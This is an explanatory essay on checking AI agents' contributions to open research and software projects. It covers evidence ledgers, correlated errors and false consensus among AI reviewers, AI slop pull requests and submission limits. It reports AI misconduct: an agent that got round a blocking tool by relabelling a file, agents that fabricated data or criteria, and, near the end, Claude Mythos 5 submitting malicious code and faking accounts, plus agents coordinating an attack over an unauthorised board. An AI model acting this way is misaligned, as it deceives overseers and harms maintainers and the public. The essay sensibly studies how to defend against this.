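Access to the code and logs makes such problems much easier to find. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two AI research systems for bad practices such as choosing convenient benchmarks. One system's choices among 20 datasets depended heavily on the order of the list. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) notes that a language model looking for planted faults was right 55% of the time when it saw only the paper, and 82% of the time when it also saw the logs and code.

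An evidence trail connects each claim in a report to the records behind it. Combining features of several recent systems, a project could build one as follows:

1. The agent submits a plan that states the question, the data, the score and what result would count as success. The project stores the plan and refuses to start the experiment without it, as the platform in *Research-Native by Construction* does.
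2. The project's own computer runs the code and writes the log. The agent can read the log but can't change it.
3. The project calculates a hash of the data, the code and the raw results, and adds these hashes to a ledger. Each ledger entry also contains the hash of the previous entry, so altering an old entry would break the chain.
4. The agent tags every claim in its report with the log line, score or reference that supports it. As in ScientistOne, a program confirms that each source exists and that the numbers match.
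5. A reviewer compares the described method with the code and the completed experiments with the plan.
6. If somebody finds a mistake, the correction becomes a new entry and the old one stays. Pratt (2026), in *Symposium*, uses this rule so that later readers can see what people relied on at the time.

The agent must not control the records used to decide whether its work passes. The IdeaHorizon Team describes an agent that tried to mark a manuscript as final. When the proper tool blocked this, the agent saved the file again with a label marking it as frozen. The platform now allows only one part of the system to write each type of record. Step 5 would also have caught Claude Fable 5's missing experiments, because the reviewer would have compared the number of experiments run with the number in the original plan.

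Checking the numbers is the easiest part to automate. Meng and colleagues found that 627 of the 639 numbers in ScientistOne's papers matched the log. Most of the other 12 were false alarms, such as the "80GB" in the name of a graphics processor. But the check allows a difference of 5%, which would be far too loose for autoresearch, where one session of more than ten hours improved the score by 2.82%. The check can also miss false descriptions, such as one ScientistOne paper's claim that its program used a language model to guide the search. The program followed fixed rules and never called a language model.

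Agents can also satisfy requirements like these with meaningless answers. The IdeaHorizon Team asked an agent to state a numerical result that would refute a historical claim. No suitable quantity existed, so the agent made up a rule that a 20-year gap would refute it. Pratt instead asks agents to explain in words what decision a claim is meant to support, because evidence that justifies a cheap follow-up experiment may not justify a medical recommendation. Pratt's software checks that citations point to something that exists, and members judge the quality of the argument.

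Producing the trail also takes time. In one 131-minute study on the IdeaHorizon platform, the simulations took 26 minutes, securing the evidence took 27, and review, writing and coordination took another 30. The team has not compared the platform with a version without these safeguards, so it can't say how much they improve the results.

An evidence trail proves what a computer ran only if the project controls that computer. Otherwise an agent can invent a log before adding it to the ledger, so the hashes have the same weakness as Folding@home's signatures. austinbaggio suggested cryptographic proofs that a program produced its claimed score, which would avoid a rerun. OtterSec found serious flaws in several systems for making such proofs. Until these systems are more reliable, the project should rerun at least the results it intends to build on.

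### An accurate record of the wrong analysis

An experiment can have a complete evidence trail and still reach a wrong conclusion. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe an agent that calculated the water balance of large river basins. Some of the map's cells were only partly land, and the agent ignored this although it had the information it needed. The program ran without errors, and the chart looked correct because its values were within a few per cent of the right ones. Rerunning the program would have reproduced the mistake.

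In the study that case comes from, agents solved about 5% of the tasks on their first attempt when they wrote their own analysis code. When they could use only tools that experts had validated, they solved 82%. The study covered only seven hydrology tasks, but the approach makes sense for any project whose contributors often repeat the same kind of calculation. Reviewers can check a tool once instead of looking for the same mistake in every submission. The project can also test for violations of known rules, such as water that appears from nowhere.

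A dataset often has no single correct analysis. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other to find no connection. Both had to use defensible methods. The first agent found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood, a statistically significant result. The second found practically no effect.

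A project could rerun both analyses and get the same answers. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the second agent's estimate was very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 points lower to 0.06 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. But a project that received only one report would not know how much the conclusion depended on the agent's choices.

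A project can commit to an analysis before the agent sees the results, or run many reasonable analyses and report the whole range of results. Fa and Culjak also want authors to submit a runnable version of their analysis, so that reviewers can use an agent to try to refute the main claim. This should be practical, since reviewers can attack an analysis easily with the same tools that make it easy to produce.

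A project can also change the data and see whether the agent changes its answer. In a test reported in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers removed the evidence for the expected answer. Agents said in only 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they gave the expected answer anyway. When the researchers reversed the evidence, agents followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. If an agent gives the same answer whatever the data show, it may be relying on what it already believes, and the experiment adds no support for the answer even if it is right.

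### Can agents reproduce each other's work?

An independent reproduction can catch mistakes that a rerun repeats. The project gives a second agent the question and a description of the method, but not the first agent's code. If the second agent writes its own program and gets the same result, that result is less likely to be due to a bug in the first program. This takes much more work than a rerun, and the second agent has to be capable enough to carry out the experiment.

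Agents have not been very reliable at this kind of work. ScienceAgentBench, released in 2025, has 102 data-analysis tasks from 44 published papers. Kuznetsov and colleagues report that the best agent solved 32.4% of them with three attempts at each. *Research-Native by Construction* cites scores of 21 to 27 out of 100 on ResearchClawBench, a 2026 test of whether agents can rediscover published findings from start to finish. Newer models probably do better, so a project should test its own agents on unpublished results that it already knows to be right or wrong.

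If agents often fail to reproduce sound work, a failed reproduction is only weak evidence against the original result. Suppose half of the submissions are sound, and an agent reproduces a third of the sound ones and 2% of the unsound ones. A successful reproduction raises the probability that a result is sound from 50% to 94%, but a failed one lowers it only to about 40%. The project can therefore use a success as evidence for accepting a result, but it should investigate a failure before rejecting the result. A success is weaker evidence if the reproducing agent uses the same language model as the agent that ran the original experiment.

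### When the data come from a laboratory

A project can rerun an analysis of laboratory data but not the measurements themselves. It should therefore get the raw files directly from the laboratory or the instrument, not from the agent. Kuznetsov and colleagues saw agents fill in missing values with random numbers when downloads failed. They recommend that every delivery of data include a list of what the agent requested, what it received and what was missing.

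The laboratory can also divide the measurements at random, give half to the agent and send the rest to the project. After the agent submits its analysis code, the project runs the code on the half the agent hasn't seen. This detects chance findings and overfitting. It won't detect a badly calibrated instrument or invented measurements, because the same fault may affect both halves. Only a new experiment, preferably in a different laboratory, can test for those problems.

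Fa and Culjak argue that without new experiments, projects should treat agents' findings in empirical sciences as hypotheses. They expect this problem to shrink as agents gain access to automated laboratories, where they can test their own explanations. But some measurements are too expensive to repeat, and others record events that won't happen again. The platform in *Research-Native by Construction* requires agents that study existing records to report how many they examined and how many they left out, and to look for evidence against their claims. Agents also can't confirm a hypothesis with the same material that suggested it.

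## Do several AI reviewers count as independent checks?

Some contributions, such as an informal argument or the interpretation of an experiment, are hard for a program to check. A project with few experts may give each one to several AI agents and accept the majority's verdict. This works well if the reviewers make their mistakes on different contributions, but AI reviewers' mistakes tend to be correlated. They may run on the same language model, or on different models trained on similar data. They also read the same text, so a persuasive argument with a hidden flaw may mislead them all.

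### What shared mistakes do to a vote

Suppose three reviewers each give the wrong verdict on 10% of contributions, independently of one another. The majority is then wrong on 2.8% of contributions, the same rate as for a quorum of two when false answers always match, and all three are wrong on 0.1%.

Now suppose that 6% of contributions fool every reviewer. Each reviewer still errs on 10% overall, so each errs on about 4.3% of the remaining contributions. If those other mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on 0.53% of the remaining contributions, and:

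wrong majority = 6% + 94% × 0.53% = 6.5%

| Reviewers | Wrong majority if all mistakes are independent | Wrong majority if 6% of contributions fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 6.07% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 6.00% |

Adding reviewers removes only the independent mistakes, so no panel of this kind can get below 6%.

Shared mistakes also make disagreement less useful as a warning. Suppose the project sends every split vote to an expert who is always right. If the three reviewers err independently, the expert sees 27% of contributions, and the share of wrong verdicts falls from 2.8% to 0.1%. If 6% of contributions fool all three reviewers, the expert sees about 11%, and wrong verdicts fall only from 6.5% to 6.0%, because nearly all the mistakes are unanimous and never reach the expert.

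### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

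Kim and colleagues also used each company's best model to mark the other models' answers. These markers overrated models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. The effect was often strongest for models from the marker's own company. This is a particular problem when agents check their work before submitting it, because they remove the mistakes their model can find. A reviewer that runs on the same model will then find few of those that are left.

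If reviewers can only answer yes or no, two wrong reviewers always agree. What matters then is how often they are wrong about the same contributions. Researchers measure this with the error correlation, which is 0 if mistakes are independent and 1 if the reviewers always err together. For *k* reviewers with an average error correlation of ρ, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent reviewers that would provide as much information:

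effective number of reviewers = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

In the example above, the error correlation is 0.57, so the three reviewers are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.56, for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models judged which of two responses was better for 400 pairs with known answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one model alone.

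Larger panels have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On 1,000 pairs, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected from independent judges. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

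The correct answers in Kohli's test were those given by a majority of 100 people, and some questions were ambiguous. But ambiguity explains only part of the result, because the nine models were equivalent to just 2.7 independent judges even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that ten people would have been equivalent to between four and six.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best reviewer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but that answer was often outvoted. A project may therefore do better to find its best reviewer and spend the rest of its budget on other kinds of checks.

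The problem extends beyond exam questions to forecasting and code. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined 34 partly correct programs for the same problem. They failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the failures came from one mistake in reasoning. An agent that reproduces an experiment with its own code may therefore repeat the first agent's mistake, even if the two programs look different.

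### Discussion makes reviewers agree

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) tested what happens when AI reviewers discuss their disagreements. Seven models from seven providers judged whether programs were correct, first separately and then over three rounds in which they saw each other's verdicts and short excerpts of their reasoning. Hidden tests determined which programs were correct.

On the 291 programs for which every model gave a readable verdict in every round, one round of discussion raised the share of unanimous votes from 39.5% to 95.2%. The majority's accuracy went from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the discussion, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, but the vote was split on 16 of them, so a project could have flagged those as doubtful. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22, and every one of those votes was unanimous. In one case, a model that had correctly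 found a bug changed its verdict, writing, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

Shu also tested why the models agreed. Showing them the others' real verdicts without any reasoning reproduced 91.5% of the rise in unanimity. Asking each model to look again, without showing it the others' answers, reproduced 79.6%. When Shu showed them random verdicts, 89.5% of the changes went towards the random majority. The models' arguments therefore had little to do with the agreement. Shu had to leave out many disputed programs because one model often failed to give a readable verdict, but the pattern was the same without that model.

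*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison using groups of three copies of the same model, repeated with three small open models. Some groups discussed their answers, while in others each copy reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. Discussion was at most about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the first answers. The share of questions with a unanimous wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher with discussion than with separate reconsideration. On questions where the copies had at first disagreed, three copies were worth barely more than one independent voter after twelve rounds.

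The reasons an agent gives for changing its mind may also come after the decision. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading the others' messages, before they had written any reasoning. For one model, 65% of the changed answers were already settled at that point, compared with 22% when it reconsidered alone. They also found that describing the sender as having a strong track record swayed all three models more than calling the sender a professor. A project should therefore hide contributors' and reviewers' reputations, as well as their names, from its AI reviewers.

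In some experiments, discussion made the answers worse. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that copies of one model were right 60.7% of the time after debating and 66.7% of the time after correcting their own work separately. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, another model was right 20.7% of the time after debating, 48.3% after separate self-correction, and 24.7% with a single attempt.

A dishonest participant can exploit this. In *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2026), cited by Kuznetsov and colleagues, one deliberately persuasive agent substantially lowered the group's accuracy while increasing its agreement on wrong answers. An honest agent can have the same effect. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models debated what was wrong with plants in photographs. Grok-4.20, one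 of the least accurate, changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases, but another model cited its reasoning 324 times as grounds for changing a verdict.

Discussion does sometimes help. *Collaborative intelligence in AI* had copies of one model discuss questions from the US medical licensing exam until they agreed. The agreed answers were significantly more accurate than a vote on their first answers, and discussion overturned a correct majority only twice. Whether discussion helps may depend on how well a model recognises a good argument when the others disagree with it. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected a wrong group consensus 34.4% of the time, while a smaller version did so 3.6% of the time.

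A project can let reviewers discuss a contribution without losing the evidence in their first verdicts. Each reviewer should submit a verdict before seeing anyone else's, and the project should keep these verdicts permanently. If the reviewers disagree at first but agree after discussion, the project should still treat the contribution as disputed and have an expert or a program check it.

### Separate answers from different models

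Separate answers are most useful when reviewers solve the problem themselves instead of judging someone else's solution. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model write 12 solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. On 30 problems from a US mathematics competition, choosing the most common answer among the 12 was right 36.7% of the time, and choosing by the model's own scores was right 30.0% of the time. Liu then had four models from different families solve each problem once, without seeing the 12 solutions or each other's work. Choosing the solution that matched the four models' most common answer was right 56.7% of the time, which was the highest possible result because none of the 12 solutions to the other problems was right.

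The advantage was smaller in other subjects. On 674 olympiad problems, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 72.6%, but on graduate-level science questions it rose only from 33.3% to 35.9%, a gain that could be due to chance.

Liu's explanation is that models which get a competition problem wrong usually give different wrong answers, while those that get it right all give the same one. Fabricated results in volunteer computing rarely matched for a similar reason. Liu calculates how often a panel of *M* models will agree on one wrong answer. If *s* is the chance that a model that errs will give the most tempting wrong answer, then:

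share of unanimous wrong answers = share of problems that every model gets wrong × *s*ᴹ

Suppose four models all get the same 10% of problems wrong, and *s* is 0.5. They will agree on a wrong answer to 10% × 0.5⁴ = 0.6% of problems. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so *s* is 1 and the share is the full 10%. In Liu's tests, the panel did not agree on a wrong answer to any of 60 problems from two years of the US competition. It did so on 4% of the olympiad problems, 3% of the graduate-level science questions and 14% of a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

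Where possible, projects should ask reviewers for specific answers. If a contributor claims that an argument improves a constant, the project can give each reviewer the assumptions, hide the claimed value and ask for the best constant they can derive. Two reviewers deriving the claimed value is much better evidence than two reading the argument and approving it. The contributor's wording also can't mislead reviewers who haven't seen it. This is harder for a long proof, but a reviewer could still derive its key steps separately.

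Using different model families can help, but not reliably. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes an earlier study of round-table discussions that found the largest gain from mixing families, while debate among copies of one model was not effective. But the three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each paired models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found that the best models from different companies shared about as many of their mistakes as three Gemini models did.

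Models make more independent errors when they differ more in ability. Hossain and colleagues measured an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective number of reviewers, from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the small models made many more mistakes. The mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, less often than GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 voting by themselves. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel was right more often, 71.3% to 68.0%. A project should therefore test a panel on contributions whose status it already knows, rather than choose one for its diversity alone.

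### Reviewers that run something

A reviewer that runs a test can catch mistakes that every reader misses. Code may look right to seven models and still crash when somebody runs it. In the earlier example, a test that exposed half of the mistakes that fool every reader would cut the 6% minimum to 3%, which no number of extra readers could do.

The project also has to decide what the test result can overrule. Shu ran a fifth of the hidden tests on each program and let the outcome replace one model's vote. This corrected the verdict on two programs before the discussion and on none afterwards. With seven voters, changing one vote changes the verdict only if the split was 4 to 3, and the discussion had left almost no votes that close.

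A failed test should therefore block a contribution no matter how the reviewers vote, unless somebody shows that the test is wrong. A passed test is weaker evidence, because the bug may be in a part of the program that the test didn't reach. When Shu let the test result overrule the panel after the discussion, whether it was a pass or a fail, only a third of the resulting changes were right. Kuznetsov and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for scientific analyses, in which reviewers from different model families base their criticism on rerunning the work and on automatic checks of its results.

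### Estimating the shared error rate

A project can measure how often its reviewers fail together if it keeps their separate verdicts and later learns which contributions were right. Suppose two reviewers have judged 500 such contributions. Each was wrong about 50, they were both wrong about 31, and they were both right about 431. If their mistakes had been independent, they would both have been wrong about only five. The model used at the start of this section, in which some contributions fool everyone and all other mistakes are independent, gives:

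shared error rate = (share both got wrong − product of their error rates) / share both got right

Here that is (6.2% − 1%) / 86.2%, or about 6.0%. The project should calculate this for every pair of reviewers and also count the contributions that fooled the whole panel. If two reviewers share many mistakes that a third avoids, replacing one of the two will help. If all the pairs share the same mistakes, the project needs a different kind of check. Hossain and colleagues warn that an average correlation can hide this difference, because the average may fall even as mistakes shared by a small group make the majority less reliable.

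The hard part is finding out which contributions were right. A project that relies on complaints will mostly learn about mistakes that are easy to notice. It should therefore check a random sample of unanimous approvals, using experts, a proof assistant or a rerun. In the example with a 6% shared error rate, about one unanimous verdict in 15 is wrong, compared with one in 730 if the reviewers err independently. A sample of 100 would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart.

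The project can also measure how often each reviewer accepts bad work by planting contributions with known errors among the ordinary ones, much as volunteer computing projects used ringers (tasks whose answers were already known). It needs contributions known to be valid to measure how often each reviewer rejects good work. Unpublished mistakes from the project's own past are better than invented ones, which may be easier to spot.

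Kohli's estimate of the effective number of judges stabilized after about 200 items, but a sample of that size leaves the shared error rate less certain. If 12 of 200 contributions fool every reviewer, the true rate is probably between 3.5% and 10%. If none do, it could still be as high as 1.5%. Liu's figures differed so much between subjects that the project should make separate estimates for proofs, code and experiments. It should repeat them whenever it changes the models.

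## How can a project protect its reviewers and its computers?

Reviewers, proof assistants and reruns can show whether a contribution is correct, but they are little help when submissions arrive faster than anyone can look at them, or when a contribution attacks the computer that checks it. Open-source software projects have the most experience with both problems, because anyone can send them a pull request and code can do harm as soon as somebody runs it.

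### Pull requests that waste reviewers' time

Maintainers call low-value work "AI slop" when it has been generated with AI and submitted with little thought. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) measured how often maintainers flag pull requests this way in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*. They searched 10,000 popular, well-established projects on the code-sharing site GitHub for terms such as "slop" or "ai spam" in the titles and labels of pull requests. After removing false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects.

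The earliest flagged pull request dates from July 2024. More projects began flagging them in mid-2025, but the monthly total was only 13 that September. It rose to 50 in October, fell towards the end of the year, and then climbed to a peak of 342 in May 2026. It then levelled off, at 327 in June and 335 in July.

These figures are a lower bound because they leave out bad pull requests that maintainers closed without using such words. Some of the growth may come from the word "slop" becoming popular. Two projects, the machine-learning library Transformers and the command-line toolkit Click, received 42% of the total, while most of the affected projects received fewer than five pull requests each. Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786, but this rate doesn't apply to AI-assisted work in general, since few maintainers would label a change they wanted this way.

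The flagged pull requests take up reviewers' time because they look ordinary. The median one changed 37 lines in two files, the same median number of files as in a large study from before AI coding tools existed. Two-thirds linked to a reported issue. Contributors disclosed their AI use at the outset in only 14% of cases, and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. Reviewers therefore can't identify these pull requests by their size or by relying on contributors to disclose AI use.

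Judging by the reasons maintainers gave, automatic tests would have stopped few of these contributions. A change can compile and pass every test and still be useless to the project. Maintainers cited a failed build for 42 and no evidence of testing for 67. They called 92 pointless and 76 duplicates, and said only that another 117 looked like AI. They gave no reason for 439, which Raskin and colleagues think may be a sign of fatigue.

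### From false reports to too many true ones

The data-transfer program curl, which runs on billions of devices, used to pay people who reported security flaws in it. Many of the reports were made up. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a set of slides by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, shows one that described a crash in a nonexistent function and supported the claim with an invented record of a debugging session.

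According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, Stenberg first asked people to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banning people failed because they could open another account the next day. Public shaming worked better, but not well enough. In January 2026, the project ended its bug bounty.

The false reports have since almost disappeared. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that they stopped in the spring and that curl's reports are now typically accurate, although AI had some part in every recent one. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he attributes the change mainly to better tools. Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js, three other widely used programs, supported his account.

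Accurate reports have proved harder to cope with because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. Somebody has to confirm the flaw, judge how serious it is, find out when it arose, write a patch and explain it to users. According to Stenberg's slides, this takes hours to days per report. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. By October, about ten a day arrived at times.

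Many accurate reports also describe minor problems. In November, an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). The project confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and classed three as not bugs. The remaining report was wrong, and Stenberg notes that its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

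The curl project has responded by making more of the work public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg announced that from 26 October people should report flaws of low or medium severity on the project's public page, where anyone can help assess them. More than 90% of past submissions fell below "high" severity. However, attackers can read about a minor flaw before the project has fixed it.

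### Maintainers who welcome AI contributions

Some maintainers welcome the change. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains a library for building terminal programs, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he recalls that early AI fixes treated symptoms and were not worth merging. Over the past year, most fixes have come close to a correct solution. People now send patches for problems they would once have only complained about, and each patch is evidence of a real user's problem.

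Before reading a contributed patch, De Icaza has Claude and ChatGPT review it, and they often find design faults that would take him hours to trace. He then sends their comments to the contributor or fixes the patch himself. This suits a library with a manageable number of contributions and a maintainer willing to pay for the models. De Icaza acknowledges that it would be difficult for a large project whose few core maintainers are already overstretched.

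He opposes rules against AI code. When he offered a tested fix to Godot, a popular game engine, and said he had used AI to make it, the project rejected it under its AI policy. His team has 60 to 80 other improvements that it can keep in its own copy of the engine. A project with such a rule punishes people who are honest about using AI and can't detect undisclosed use. The low disclosure rates at curl and in the flagged pull requests suggest that many contributors don't disclose it.

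### What a filter can do

An automatic gate is a set of checks that a submission must pass before a person sees it. It might confirm that the code builds, that the contributor has included a test and that nobody has already sent the same change. In a Lean project, CI acts as a gate by compiling every proof.

Suppose a project receives 1,000 submissions, of which 50 (5%) are sound, and screens them with a gate before people review them. The gate passes 95% of the sound submissions and 10% of the rest, which on average is 47.5 sound submissions and 95 others. People then read about 143 submissions instead of 1,000, and a third of those are sound instead of a twentieth. The project loses two or three sound submissions.

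The table shows what happens to this gate when conditions change.

| Situation | Submissions | People must read | Share of those that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 1,000 | 143 | 33% |
| Seven times as many submissions arrive | 7,000 | 998 | 33% |
| Contributors learn to pass, so half of the unsound work gets through | 1,000 | 523 | 9% |
| Half of all submissions are sound | 1,000 | 525 | 90% |

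The second row shows that a gate relieves reviewers only for a time, because their workload returns to its original level if submissions grow sevenfold. The outcome in the third row is likely when agents can test their work against the gate before submitting, since they will keep revising until it passes. A gate that checks only form, such as whether a description has the right headings, is especially easy for agents to learn to pass.

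The last row resembles curl's present situation. The gate still removes 90% of the unsound work, but reviewers have 525 submissions to read because most of what reaches them deserves attention. A better filter would hardly help, so the project needs more people or contributors who do more of the work themselves. With a security report, for example, they could supply a program that demonstrates the flaw, which Stenberg says AI tools now often do well.

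It is hard to measure how much good work a gate rejects. In the first example, the gate rejects about 857 submissions, of which two or three are sound, so a person who reread 100 of them would probably find no sound ones. The project can instead run sound contributions it accepted in the past through the gate and count how many fail.

### Four ways to limit who submits

A project can also reduce what reaches the gate.

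| Control | What it discourages | How a determined person gets round it | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost, such as a puzzle or a required test | Careless submissions in bulk | Automating the task | People with little time or slow computers |
| Rate limit | Many submissions from one account | Opening more accounts | The most productive contributors |
| Sponsorship by a known member | Submissions from strangers | Winning a member's trust | Capable people without contacts |
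| Deposit | Submissions with little chance of success | Paying | People without money or a means of payment, and many who want to stay anonymous |

Requiring effort from contributors works best when it also saves the reviewer effort. EinsteinArena's registration puzzle slows down anyone opening thousands of accounts but produces nothing useful. A test that fails without the contributor's patch and passes with it is harder to produce and gives the reviewer something to run. The project has to run the test itself, because an agent can invent test output as easily as it can invent a debugging session.

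GitHub now lets every project on the site cap how many pull requests a person without write access may have open at once, as *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains. Pull requests opened by the person's AI agent count towards the cap, and maintainers can exempt contributors they trust. GitHub argues that a cap makes people choose their best work before asking anyone to read it. The curl project set its cap at two, according to Stenberg's October 2026 newsletter *Daniel's week*, which also reports a steep rise in AI-aided pull requests.

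A cap is less effective when many people each send one bad pull request. The 1,786 flagged pull requests came from 1,074 authors, so a limit of one per author over the whole two years would still have let 60% of the pull requests through. A cap in one project also doesn't stop someone from sending pull requests to hundreds of projects. GitHub says it is exploring ways to close this gap.

Some projects, such as the terminal program Ghostty, require newcomers to have a member vouch for them. This deals with the many authors who appear once and never return, but it would also have hindered v08ltu, the pseudonymous commenter who helped to obtain one of Polymath8's confirmed results. A project can soften the rule by requiring a sponsor only for submissions and letting strangers join discussions, where members can get to know them. Sponsors also need something to lose, because otherwise one person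 can vouch for a string of their own accounts.

A project can require a deposit, which it returns if it accepts the submission. Suppose an accepted contribution is worth $50 to the contributor and the deposit is $20. Submitting is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is above 20/(50 + 20), or about 29%. Without the deposit, an agent's operator could profitably submit work with a 1% chance, since producing another attempt costs almost nothing. However, contributors lose their deposits when the project wrongly refuses their work. The project should at least refund deposits for honest mistakes, and it should not keep the forfeited money, which would give it a reason to refuse good work. Even a refundable $20 would deter many volunteers, who expect no payment.

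Every barrier also discourages beginners, some of whom would have become valuable contributors. Unlike most overloaded maintainers, Peter Steinberger, who developed the AI agent OpenClaw, calls anyone's first pull request a victory for society, whatever its quality (heise, *GitHub introduces measures against AI slop*). A cap on submissions discourages beginners less than requiring a sponsor or a deposit, because they can still submit one rough attempt.

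### Projects that refuse outside code

Since February 2026, GitHub has also let maintainers turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). A few projects are nearly as strict. Flue, a toolkit for building agents, automatically closes every outside pull request and turns it into a bug report or a discussion (MacManus, *PRs NOT Welcome*, 2026). Flue's maintainers then have their own agents write the code.

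Vercel, a software company, uses its own agents to help maintain an open-source toolkit that had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. One agent reproduces a reported bug, another fixes it, another reviews the fix, and a person decides whether to merge it. Vercel says that after four weeks its agents were writing 25–35% of the pull requests it merged and closing 70–80% of issues. Its engineer Lars Grammel argues that maintainers come to trust a particular agent and prompt after seeing it handle many bugs of the same kind. They can't build that trust in a stranger's agent, because they don't know how it works or whether its owner has changed it.

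A research project could accept conjectures and suggested experiments from outsiders and have its own agents do the work. It would then avoid running strangers' code, but it would have to pay for the computing. It would also miss solutions that its own agents can't find, and getting those may be the main reason to open a research project to outsiders.

### Contributions that attack the project

Filters and limits are designed for careless or overeager contributors, but a hostile contributor will take care to pass them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that a model under test had become a hostile contributor.

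AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against misuse were turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

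AISI's *Incident Report* warns against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions, but acknowledges that several attempts nearly succeeded and that vigilant people stopped them when no technical barrier would have. Overworked maintainers are less likely to be vigilant, so the large number of ordinary submissions makes hostile ones more dangerous.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less pronounced results. A project therefore can't establish that an agent is safe by asking it what it would do.

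Agents can also work together when their operators believe they are separate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes OpenAI agents that used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that there were about 1,200 of these agents, each in its own isolated environment.

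Both incidents cast doubt on evidence that projects commonly rely on. One agent may control several accounts that support a change, so a maintainer should judge the change by its content and ignore how many people seem to want it. A quorum of agents running on separate computers protects against collusion only if the agents cannot communicate with each other.

### The xz backdoor

A good record doesn't guarantee that a contributor is trustworthy either. Most Linux systems include the compression software xz, which one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained for years. In late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. Other accounts, probably part of the same scheme, complained that the project was moving too slowly and urged Collin to accept help. By 2023, Jia Tan was a maintainer and could publish new versions.

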